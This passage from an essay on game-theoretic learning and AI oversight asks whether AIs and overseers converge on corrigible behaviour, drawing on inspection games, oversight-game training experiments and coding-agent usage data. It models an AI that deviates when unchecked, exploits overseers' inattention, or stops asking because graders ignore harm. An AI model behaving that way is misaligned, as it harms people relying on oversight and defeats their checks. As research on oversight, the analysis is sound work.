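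Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, found a common cause for many such failures. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule, including the three above, is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium.

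The inspection game shows why. If the cost of checking halves, the equilibrium rate of deviation falls from 20% to 10%, while the rate of checking stays at 20%. A rule that works in this new game must leave the AI's deviation rate unchanged when the AI deviates 10% of the time and the human checks 20% of the time. But the AI's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave that rate unchanged in the original game. Other inspection costs give the same result for other deviation rates. So as long as the human checks 20% of the time, the rule does not move the AI back to its equilibrium rate. By the same reasoning, the human does not return to the equilibrium rate of checking while the AI deviates 20% of the time. Small disturbances therefore do not die out.

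This reasoning applies to smooth rules, in which a small change in behaviour leads to a small change in the adjustment. Fictitious play jumps from one action to another, so its estimates can still converge in the inspection game. Hart and Mas-Colell's own proof uses a three-player game in which each player wants to differ from the next.

The theorem does not apply to zero-sum and potential games, because each player's payoffs there reveal something about the other's. Brandenburger and Aumann observed that rational players are in equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and the others' actual strategies. Players with an uncoupled rule use exactly this information, but the theorem shows that it does not guarantee they will reach equilibrium.

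Uncoupled rules can, however, lead to correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions depend on related signals. This would be enough in the inspection game, because its only correlated equilibrium is the mixed one. In the ask-and-oversee game, the correlated equilibria include much worse results, such as the calendar arrangement in which the harm goes uncorrected half the time.

### What memory and forecasting add

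The three rules use little information about the past, and later work shows that this matters. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that uncoupled players can reach a pure equilibrium, where one exists, if they experiment at random and remember the last two rounds. Under one simple rule of this type, a player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it.

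*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers learning rules under which players remember only the last round and don't know each other's payoffs. It confirms that, for almost any size of game with three or more players, no such rule leads play to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players and each has few actions, one such rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium. This is encouraging if real games resemble random draws from the set of all games, but oversight games may not, since designers choose their payoffs.

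Forecasting can help players reach mixed equilibria. Suppose each player in the inspection game responds to a forecast of the other's rate, made by adding the rate's recent trend to its current value. The AI then starts to comply when checks are rising but still below 20%, and the circles of gradient play turn into inward spirals. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes all their actions, some uncoupled rule with extra memory leads to it from nearby starting points. However, they also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both, so designers would have to fit the rule to the game.

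The mixed equilibrium of the ask-and-oversee game is harder still to learn. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) shows that, in coordination games like this one, a form of gradient play with memory can reach the mixed equilibrium only if the learning rule's memory is itself unstable. Sensible learners are therefore unlikely to end up asking and overseeing 20% of the time.

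Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. Their players can use everyone's payoffs, as long as the current strategies determine the next ones continuously and without randomness. The paper proves that in some games every such rule has starting points that do not lead to equilibrium. In its example, the equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategies has no hole, so it can't flow continuously onto that loop without tearing, and some starting points must fail to reach equilibrium. For a range of similar games, the paper shows that no such rule converges even to the set of approximate equilibria.

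Their loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs, which are rare. They point out that in games without such ties, a rule that computes an equilibrium in advance and heads straight for it always works. This is hardly learning, and the computation may take an impractically long time in a large game.

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) therefore suspect that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if some rule reached equilibrium in every game, and players could always compute its next step quickly, there would also be a fast method for finding equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt exists. The conjecture is hard to prove because the rule could take an enormous number of quick steps. They prove a weaker version, for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress towards equilibrium.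 Computation isn't a problem in games as small as the three examples here, but it could be when many AI systems and overseers all adapt to each other.

### Learners with beliefs about whole strategies

Players can also combine learning with reasoning. A Bayesian player in a repeated game assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be following over the entire game, updates them after each round, and chooses the plan with the best expected payoff. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, such players come to play an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game if each gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy from the start. Their forecasts of each other's actions then become accurate, and they are already choosing best responses to those forecasts. (Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be wrong.)

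Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why this condition is hard to meet. In this game, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the other defects, and defect from then on. The best plan for a player with these beliefs is another strategy of the same form, so each player has considered the strategy the other uses. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best plan is no longer among the strategies they consider, so each player uses a strategy the other has ruled out.

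Fictitious play has the same defect, because a player using it in effect believes that the opponent acts at a fixed, unknown rate, when the opponent is learning too. In round 30 of the inspection game above, the AI puts the chance of a check at 32%, although the human has not checked for seven rounds and will not check for another 25. The AI's estimate of the long-run average improves over time without making its forecast for the next round any better.

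John Nachbar proved that such conflicts are hard to avoid if players consider a wide range of strategies and choose best responses. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, rational players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other. In the inspection game, for example, if each player were certain of the other's next move, the AI would deviate whenever it expected no check, and the human would check whenever they expected a deviation, so one of them would have to be wrong. Both can predict each other's probabilities correctly only if they randomise at exactly the equilibrium rates. A rational player has no reason to do that unless they are exactly indifferent between their options, and small unknown differences in payoffs make that very unlikely.

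Leike and colleagues solve this with a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best plans of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. The set is built using a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by randomising its answer with equal odds, much as the players in the inspection game have to randomise.

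A Bayesian player who must also learn how the environment works may forever avoid an action that could cause a permanent loss, and so never find out whether it was dangerous. Leike and colleagues get around this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. They prove that if every player does this, play converges to an approximate equilibrium. An overseer might reasonably refuse to test a hypothesis this way if the possible loss is catastrophic.

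Leike and colleagues call their results purely theoretical. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot tell when an answer has become reliable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to a single set of strategies that works for any computable game. Neither result determines which equilibrium the players will reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two players who use Thompson sampling will not necessarily learn to cooperate, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

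### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Proving that learners converge to an equilibrium doesn't show that they converge to the corrigible one. The policy-gradient theorem, for instance, guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, and Leonardos and colleagues note that this equilibrium need not maximize the potential. In the ask-and-oversee game, the theorem holds whether learners settle on play and trust or on ask and oversee.

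Suppose both players use fictitious play and start by giving the other's cooperative action a probability of 10%, with the weight of ten imaginary rounds. This is below the 20% threshold, so the AI plays and the human trusts. Both estimates then fall, reaching 5% after ten rounds, and the players never switch. If both estimates start at 50%, the AI asks and the human oversees. Both estimates then rise, reaching 75% after ten rounds, and the players stay in the corrigible equilibrium for good.

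If their starting estimates differ, the outcome depends on how much weight each gives to the past. Suppose the AI starts with a 50% estimate that the human will oversee, and the human starts with a 10% estimate that the AI will ask, again with the weight of ten imaginary rounds each. The AI asks and the human trusts, but after two requests the human's estimate reaches 25% and they begin to oversee. The AI still puts the chance of oversight at 42%, so it keeps asking, and the corrigible equilibrium follows. But a human with long experience of software that rarely asked might give the same 10% estimate the weight of 1,000 rounds. It would then take about 125 requests to change their mind, but the AI stops asking after about 15, so they end up at play and trust.

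Different rules can also lead from the same starting point to different equilibria. Suppose that at first half of the AI systems ask and only 1% of the humans oversee. Under gradient play with small steps, the rate of asking dips to about 43% while overseeing rises steadily, and both then climb to 100%. Under replicator dynamics, overseeing spreads slowly at first, because so few humans oversee that others seldom see the benefit and copy them. By the time asking has fallen to 20%, overseeing has reached only about 3%, and both then decline towards zero. Dekel's doubt about whether studying adaptation would end disputes over assumptions applies here too, because people can still disagree about which rule describes the players.

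A rule like Hart and Mas-Colell's, with random experiments and two rounds of memory, is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in this game. But it responds only to whether an action was a best response, not to how much was at stake. If the players start at random, they reach the corrigible equilibrium half the time and the play-and-trust equilibrium the other half, no matter how large the harm is.

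Gradient play favours the corrigible equilibrium much more. With an expected harm of 0.5, it leads there whenever the initial rates of asking and overseeing add up to more than 40%, which is true of 92% of all possible pairs of rates. This threshold falls as the expected harm rises. At an expected harm of 50, it is 0.4%, and only about one in 125,000 pairs leads to play and trust instead.

Real players do not start from random rates, though. If the AI has never asked and the human has never overseen, both rates are zero. Asking alone then loses 0.1 however large the harm is, so under gradient play neither player moves. Enough random exploration can get them to move. If each player picks an action at random on a share α of occasions, each sees the other's cooperative action at least α/2 of the time, which exceeds the 20% threshold only if α is above 40%. With an expected harm of 50, the threshold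 is 0.2%, so exploring on slightly more than 0.4% of occasions is enough.

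## Experiments in which overseers and machines adapt to each other

Overman and Bayati tested the learning-based justification directly. They proved several results about their oversight game, then trained pairs of players on it, first in a simulated maze and then in tasks where an AI assistant uses email, smart locks and other tools. All the players were programs. Evidence about people comes from experiments where they played against learning machines, and from records of how programmers supervise a coding agent.

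### When the AI's gain cannot hurt the human

In Overman and Bayati's model, an agent that has finished its training proposes each action, and the AI player decides only whether to play or ask. An AI that learns for itself when to ask may come to ask less, and Overman and Bayati wanted to know when this could harm the human.

They assume a Markov potential game, in which each player's long-run value has two parts:

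- AI's value = Φ + a private term that depends only on the human's policy
- Human's value = Φ + a private term that depends only on the AI's policy

Φ is the potential, which both players share. They add an "ask-burden" condition, which requires that the human's private term does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in a single situation. In other words, requests bring the human no private benefit. If the AI then gains from such a switch, the human cannot lose:

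1. The human's policy has not changed, so the AI's private term has not changed either. The AI's gain must come from a rise in Φ.
2. A rise in Φ raises the human's value by the same amount.
3. The human's private term does not fall, so the human's value does not fall.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that in the ask-and-oversee game each request is worth an extra 0.3 to the human, perhaps because they learn from it how the system works. If the human trusts, switching from asking to playing raises the AI's payoff from −0.6 to −0.5 but lowers the human's from −0.3 to −0.5.

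The theorem is also limited because it holds the human's policy fixed. In the original ask-and-oversee game, when the human trusts, the AI and the human each gain 0.1 if the AI switches from asking to playing. But they are then at play and trust, where each is 0.3 worse off than at ask and oversee. Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a series of switches, again with the human's policy fixed. An AI could therefore stop asking in one situation after another without making the human worse off, because the human had already stopped overseeing.

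Players with identical rewards always meet the ask-burden condition, since neither has a private term. Overman and Bayati also describe a way to meet it with different rewards, which requires that the overseer's only possible intervention after a request is to shut the system down, that requests lower the human's reward but not the AI's, and that the human values going ahead at least as much as the AI does. The last requirement excludes conflicts like the one in the inspection game, where the AI gains 1 and the human loses 5 from an unchecked deviation. An AI that values going ahead also has no reason to ask under these rules, because a request can only affect whether the human shuts it down.

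### The safe equilibrium and the size of the penalty

Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium exists when the players share a reward, but their "equilibrium" requires only that neither player can improve the result by a change that keeps the pair of policies safe. From the pairs that never lead to an unsafe action, they pick the one with the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing. No safe change can improve on this pair, because among safe pairs the shared reward consists only of those costs.

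A player might still gain by a change that makes the pair unsafe. Suppose the expected harm in the ask-and-oversee game is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Ask and oversee is still the only safe pair, so it counts as an equilibrium in this sense. But it yields −0.2, and the AI can raise the payoff to −0.15 by switching to playing, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

In an appendix, Overman and Bayati replace the restriction to safe policies with a large penalty for violations. They assume that every unsafe pair of policies has at least some probability η of causing a violation. If the penalty exceeds

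(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ) × η),

where γ is the discount factor, then every pair of policies that maximises the shared value is safe. With costs of 0.1 each and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 20/η, so a penalty of 50 is enough if every unsafe pair causes a violation more than 40% of the time. This assumption cannot hold if players may randomise freely, because they could then make violations as rare as they liked. The proof also counts a violation at its full penalty however late it occurs, although the model discounts later rewards. Distant dangers could therefore require a larger penalty than the formula gives.

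For any number of steps, as in the one-step game, a larger penalty makes the play-and-trust equilibrium harder to reach but does not remove it, even above the threshold. The theorem describes the best pairs of policies, but learners can stop at an equilibrium that is not the best.

### Training in a maze

The maze is a 10-by-12 grid with dirt paths, grass and a goal. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach the goal along the paths, then placed lava, which it had never encountered, at three points on its usual route.

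They then added the oversight game, with a shared reward. The reward falls by 50 for entering lava, by 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and by 0.05 for every step. The simulated human recognises immediate danger but does not know where the goal is. When the AI asks and the human oversees, the system takes a random step that avoids the lava.

Both players began by intervening about half the time and learned separately by policy gradient over 5,000 rounds of updates. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds, while the rates of asking and overseeing both fell to 28.2%. The players learned to intervene near the lava and leave the agent alone elsewhere. The agent still reached the goal, even though the overseer's corrections were random.

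Overman and Bayati also tried unequal penalties, with only the AI penalized for asking (by 0.05) and only the human penalized for overseeing (by 0.5). Violations again fell to zero. The AI asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw on about 32%, so on at least 8% of steps the AI asked and the human did not oversee.

This result is much better than the theory guarantees for unequal rewards. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). Here κ is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the bound is 200, the same loss as from four violations.

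### Training two language models

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use simulated tools. Overman and Bayati had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a decision problem with about ten situations, at most three of them risky. In one scenario, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone they invited by email. Searching the mailbox is safe, but deciding who counts as a guest and how long their access should last is risky because the user's instructions leave both unclear.

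Asking and overseeing each lower the payoff by 3, and completing the task raises it by 30. A risky step taken without oversight has a 70% to 95% chance of a penalty between 18 and 50. In the smart-lock scenario, reviewing only the two risky steps gives an average payoff of about 21, compared with −32 for reviewing nothing and about −18 for reviewing every step.

Both players used the same language model, a version of Qwen3 with 30.5 billion parameters. Overman and Bayati trained only the adapters, a small set of additional weights for each player. They trained on 114 scenarios and tested on 30 others. The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The table gives the average rates over ten runs.

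| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky situations, before training** | about 85% | about 85% |
| **Risky situations, after training** | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| **Safe situations, before training** | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| **Safe situations, after training** | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The AI asked at least 97.9% of the time in risky situations in every run. The rate varied more in safe situations, from 0% to 19.3%. Overman and Bayati describe these as the ten successful runs and do not report whether any others failed.

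### How much the training runs show

Two learners who adjust separately can settle on selective oversight without communicating. This supports using learning to justify predicting a corrigible equilibrium, but the experimental conditions strongly favoured that equilibrium.

The models already cooperated in most risky situations before training. Their prompts told the AI to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action could be risky, and told the overseer to oversee in similar cases. If one counts only the penalty, asking at a risky step is worthwhile when the chance of oversight is above 6% to 24%, depending on how harmful the step is. That chance started at about 85%. In training, the models mostly learned to stop intervening in safe situations.

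Overman and Bayati did not try starting the players from play and trust, which would have been a harder test. During training, the players chose at random 10% of the time, so each would have seen the other cooperate only about 5% of the time. This is below even the lowest threshold, so the players might well have stayed at play and trust.

The two players were also unusually likely to agree about which situations were risky, because they shared a base model and had almost identical prompts. The descriptions made agreement easier. At one risky step in the smart-lock scenario, for example, the prompt included the fact that the user had given no end time. Oversight also never failed, so a step was always safe if the AI asked and the other model oversaw.

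A real overseer may disagree with the AI about what is risky, or may miss the problem during a review. Real overseers also have no designed reward that subtracts exactly 3 for attention and reveals each mistake immediately. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

The convergence theorem for potential games does not fully explain the results either. It assumes that each player follows the gradient of its long-run reward, but the language-model runs credited each choice only with the reward at that step, not with its effect on later steps.

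### People against a learning machine

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments with 20 people each. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on their own position *h* and on a number *m* that the machine chose. They could not see *m* or any information about the machine's goals, so they had to learn from the bar.

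The machine had a different cost to minimize, ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*², which is lowest when both numbers are 0. For any fixed *h*, its best response is to set *m* equal to *h*. The costs stayed the same in all three experiments, but the machine learned differently in each.

- **Adjusting its action.** The machine kept moving *m* in the direction that lowered its cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they ended up near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the best point a person can reach if the machine always responds optimally to their position. People had lower costs there.
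- **Estimating the person's reactions.** The machine set *m* by a rule based on *h*. It compared pairs of trials to estimate how the person reacted, then adopted the best rule given that estimate. Behaviour moved towards an equilibrium in which each side is right about how the other reacts. This helped the people and hurt the machine. The change was statistically significant in how people reacted but not in the positions they chose.
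- **Adjusting its rule.** The machine tried two slightly different rules, measured its own cost under each, and changed the rule in the better direction. This is a policy-gradient method. Over repeated rounds, behaviour moved to the machine's own optimum, at the people's expense.

### How the learning rule selects the outcome

The same payoffs can lead to different results. In a simple example, the machine's cost is the same as in the experiments and the person's cost is (*h* − 2)² + (*m* + 1)², a formula chosen for illustration rather than taken from Chasnov and colleagues.

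If the machine barely moves while the person experiments, the person treats *m* as fixed and finds that *h* = 2 is best. The machine then drifts to its best response, *m* = 2. If the machine matches the person almost instantly, *m* is effectively always equal to *h*, so the person's cost is (*h* − 2)² + (*h* + 1)², which is lowest at *h* = 0.5.

Finally, suppose the machine has learned the rule *m* = 2*h*. The person's cost becomes (*h* − 2)² + (2*h* + 1)² = 5*h*² + 5, so the person's best position is 0, which is also where the machine's objective would put the person.

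| Machine's behaviour | Person's position | Machine's number | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts very slowly | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Matches the person at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Follows the rule *m* = 2*h* | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The person responds optimally in every row. The machine's rule determines how *m* changes when the person moves, and so which position looks best to them. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the machine learns as well as what both sides want.

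The effect of speed also shows that the participants adjusted to what the bar did after the machine had reacted. If both sides had instead followed the gradient of their own immediate cost, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where they could settle. The participants were therefore unlike Mailath's naive learners, who ignore how their own behaviour affects what others do later.

Chasnov and colleagues found that the machine's final costs in the policy-gradient experiment did not differ significantly from the lowest possible. But with only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The machine's final rules did differ significantly from the predicted ones, even though the positions people chose had moved as expected.

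### Speed and the overseer's display

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test of adaptation speed with people recruited online, 30 for each version of the game. In every version, the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. People again ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and near the human-led equilibrium when it adapted quickly.

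Isa and colleagues also varied what people could see. One display was a circle whose size showed the person's current cost. The other was a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which accurately showed what nearby positions would cost if the machine stayed still, but not how the machine would respond. With the dots, people's choices shifted towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for them than the human-led one. Isa and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the dots when they cannot anticipate the machine's response.

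Isa and colleagues found the same effect of speed in a simulation of a person who tries two nearby positions, gives the machine ten steps to react to each, and moves towards the better one. The comparison shows only the effect of the person's own move if the machine hardly moves in those ten steps, but it also includes the machine's reaction if the machine catches up.

The same difference could matter a lot in the inspection game, where the human averages −1 in equilibrium. If the AI reacts quickly to the rate of checking, a human who tries different rates will find that deviations stop once checks exceed 20%. By checking slightly more often than that, the human loses only about 0.2 on average. But if the AI adjusts slowly and learns how people respond, it may discover that they stop checking when it deviates slightly less than 20% of the time. The AI then gains almost 0.2 on average, and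 the human loses almost 1.

These figures are calculated from the payoffs, and the experiments did not test this kind of game. Participants could vary their choices continuously and immediately saw the effect on their costs, whereas an overseer may wait months to learn how an AI system responds to a new rate of checking.

### Programmers and a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from everyday use of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default needs the user's approval for each action. Users can instead approve everything automatically, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

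Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for problems. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* has a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but more than 90% of turns still ran without an interruption.

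The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

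These figures show that oversight changes with experience, which a model with fixed human behaviour would leave out. They do not show whether users are approaching an equilibrium, let alone a corrigible one, because they do not measure the time and effort that checking takes or how much harm goes unnoticed. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off eventually, which would show that users had settled into a habit, though possibly a poor one.

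The trend may also partly reflect which users stay. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that the default settings push new users towards approving each step, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

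The users' choices also do not match those in the ask-and-oversee game. A Claude Code user can interrupt an agent that has not asked for anything, which Overman and Bayati rule out. A user who approves actions automatically but watches closely could be overseeing the agent effectively.

Users who come to approve more actions automatically may have learned which steps are safe, like the players in the maze, or they may have learned that checking rarely turns up a problem and stopped paying attention. Telling these apart would require separate rates of automatic approval for risky and safe actions. The closest figures come from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks are riskier, one would hope for more involvement in them, but Anthropic measured complexity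 here, not risk. It also relied on Claude to judge whether a person was involved, and Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

A developer could get better evidence by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and recording how many of the errors users catch as they gain experience.

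## Whether training an AI counts as learning to play with its overseers

Overman and Bayati's simulated players trained with each other, and their feedback was the payoff in the model. Developers train commercial AI systems very differently. A learning-based prediction of how such a system and its overseers will behave needs five premises:

1. The players face the same game, or very similar ones, many times.
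2. They face the same opponents, or new ones who behave like the old ones.
3. Both sides adapt.
4. The feedback they adapt to reflects the payoffs in the model.
5. They keep adapting until their behaviour settles.

Repetition is the easiest premise to meet, because an AI can practise a type of task in training far more often than any person could. But it is hard to say which tasks count as the same game. An AI that learned to ask before deleting test files may later be able to alter a hospital's records. The learning rules in the theory apply to a fixed game with a fixed list of actions, so they do not determine whether the AI will treat these two situations alike.

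### Feedback from graders

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People rarely score each response. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from another language model that applies written criteria. In coding tasks, it may come from an automatic test.

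In training, the AI plays mostly against graders, which may behave differently from its later overseers. If a grader in the inspection game detects 60% of deviations, deviating earns the AI 1 − 5 × 0.6 = −2 on average, so it learns to comply. If its later overseers check only 10% of the time, deviating would earn it 0.5 on average. The AI may keep complying, which is better for the overseers than the game's equilibrium, but it did not learn to comply by adapting to them.

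Graders can also change the payoffs. Suppose a grader in the ask-and-oversee game sees only whether the AI finishes the task and how often it interrupts, and not the harm. Asking then lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 with no benefit, so playing is strictly dominant. The AI will learn to play, and longer training will not change that. Convergence theorems would apply to this training, but they would describe the game with the grader rather than the game with the overseers.

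### Agents that had only met each other

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested what happens when agents train with one kind of partner and then work with another. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, which earns them both 20 points.

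Some agents learned by self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself. Others learned in a small population of agents playing with one another. A third type learned with a model of human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing about 16 games in each kitchen and built this model from half of those games.

All the agents then played with a separate model that imitated human play, built from the other half of the games. The agents that had trained only with other agents did very well among themselves but far worse with this model, and struggled even to match an agent that copied human moves. The model's poor play explains only part of the drop, since an agent that had trained with it scored much higher.

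Next, 60 people recruited online each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Agents that had trained with the human model did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out what kind of play the agents were trained to work with and adapted to it, which the stand-in could not do.

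The failures came from conventions the self-play agents had formed in training. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one. People used both, so the agent would wait at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Self-play had worked well in competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues explain that in a zero-sum game, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help a player who has prepared for the best reply, but when the payoff is shared, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both. In the ask-and-oversee game, suppose one AI and its training partner converge on ask and oversee, while another pair converges on play and trust. If the pairs then exchange partners, both new pairs get −0.6, which is worse than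 either equilibrium, even though each player still uses an equilibrium strategy.

### Training with unfamiliar partners

The 2019 agents could fail even in the game's simplest kitchen, where either cook could make the soup alone. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a human partner leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion.

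Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues later tried this and found that it helped self-play agents work with people. Zhang and colleagues also varied the partners. They trained a population of agents by self-play in many generated kitchens, and kept half-trained versions to represent less skilled partners. A new agent then learned by playing with this population. It also had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

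Zhang and colleagues also used a simpler game, in which two agents score by both going to the same goal when there are two to choose from. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners as well as varied positions. Varied surroundings alone did not stop the self-play agents from forming private conventions.

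In the kitchen game, 73 people each played with six types of agent. The agents trained with varied partners and kitchens scored highest, and people rated them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. These agents had never trained in the kitchens used for the test, whereas four of the other five types had. But in a 40-person study reported in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents generally scored lower when paired with people than when paired with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in how much Overcooked the people had played.

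A language model starts with a lot of information about human conventions, so it should be less likely than these agents to invent its own. Even so, the experiments suggest weakening the premise that the opponents stay the same, so that it requires only that the training partners vary at least as much as the later ones. For example, an AI whose graders read every request carefully has had no practice with an overseer who approves half of them unread.

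### Fixed weights and changing people

Developers usually fix a model's weights when they release it. The model can still respond to earlier parts of a conversation, and some products store notes between sessions, but its training has stopped. Its users keep adapting, as Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show.

Learning is easier to predict when only one side adapts. If the AI's behaviour stays the same and people see the results, they should learn a best response to it. In the ask-and-oversee game, they learn to oversee if the AI asks more than 20% of the time, and to trust it otherwise. In the inspection game, an AI that deviates 10% of the time gives people a reason to stop checking. If they stop, they lose 0.5 on average, half of what they lose in equilibrium, and the AI doesn't learn to exploit their inattention. The outcome depends on how often the AI happens to deviate after training.

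Replacing the model disrupts this process. Suppose someone has used an AI 100 times without checking and later found that it deviated 10 times. A new model then deviates 30% of the time. If they estimate the deviation rate from the whole record, their estimate reaches 20% only after 100 uses of the new model (40 deviations in 200 uses). By then they have lost 150 to the new model's unchecked deviations. If a third model replaces the second after only 50 uses, their estimate will not have reached the second model's deviation rate by the time of the switch.

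People who give more weight to recent experience would adjust faster, but they may not have long before the next model arrives. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was already available and OpenAI was planning to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

### Many copies and successive models

Someone who favours the learning-based justification could reply that the relevant player is a series of models. Many copies of a model talk with many users. The resulting conversations, ratings and complaints influence how the developer trains the next model, and users then adapt to that one. This resembles Nash's mass-action interpretation, in which populations accumulate experience and no individual has to understand the game.

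The reply restores several of the premises. The populations meet constantly, the AI's opponents include its real overseers, and both sides adapt. Some of the feedback now comes from the people whose payoffs appear in the model. Developers also contribute when they withhold a badly behaved AI, because this keeps its behaviour from spreading.

The comparison is imperfect because Nash's participants can change their strategies one at a time, while a new release changes every copy of an AI model at once. Wagner's example of imitation showed that a population may never settle if all its members revise their strategies at the same time. Whether a line of AI models settles depends on how strongly each release affects users' behaviour, and therefore the next set of training data.

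### When repeated retraining settles

The study of such loops is called "performative prediction", after *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that people produce in response to it. Retraining on that data gives the same model, so the developer has no reason to change it.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives three conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. The measure of error must rise steeply enough on either side of the best model, it must change smoothly, and the data must respond only weakly to changes in the model. If any condition fails, there is no general guarantee of convergence.

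*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example that never settles. In an oversight version of it, a model forecasts the chance that a type of task will fail, and people check the task if the forecast is above 50%. The task always fails if unchecked and never fails if checked. The table compares a developer who retrains on the latest round with one who retrains on all rounds so far.

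| Round | Forecast (latest round) | Result | Forecast (all rounds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Fails | 0% | Fails |
| 2 | 100% | Succeeds | 100% | Succeeds |
| 3 | 0% | Fails | 50% | Fails |
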